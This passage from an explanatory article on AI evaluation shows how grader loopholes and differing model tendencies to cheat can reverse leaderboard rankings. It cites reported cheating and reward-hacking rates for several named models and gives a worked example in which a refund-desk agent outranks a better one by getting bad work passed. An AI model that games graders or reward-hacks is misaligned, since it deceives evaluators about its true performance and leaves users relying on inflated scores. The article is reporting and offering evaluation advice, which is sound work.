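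This can happen because, under the pass-rate formula, the reported score always rises with the true one if s and f are the same for every system and s is larger than f. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, systems whose true rates are 50%, 60% and 70% score 55%, 62% and 69%. The scores are off by one to five points, but the order is right. Wrong labels on pictures probably come close to meeting this condition, because they lower the score of every classifier that doesn't exploit them, and few classifiers could.

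The argument fails when some systems use shortcuts more than others, as in the pair compared in the first section. One system did good work 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the grader passes 20% of the better system's bad work, the worse system scores higher once the grader passes more than 34% of the worse system's bad work.

Recent tests suggest that models' tendency to take shortcuts varies enough to cause this. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, gives each model a probability of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, on which rates of reward hacking range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

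These rates come from tests designed to measure cheating, so they don't show how many points any model gains by cheating on an ordinary leaderboard. A model willing to cheat gains nothing if the grader has no loopholes. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the tendency to cheat. Which of two systems ranks higher may therefore depend on how well the evaluator has closed the loopholes and what the instructions say about using them.

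Before relying on a ranking, an evaluator can read the same number of randomly chosen passes from each leading system. The refund desk's original grader ranks the curt agent first, by 65 to 62, although the curt agent does much less good work. Reading 20 passes from each agent would be enough to raise doubts, since about 11 of the curt agent's passes would be false, compared with two or three of the original agent's.
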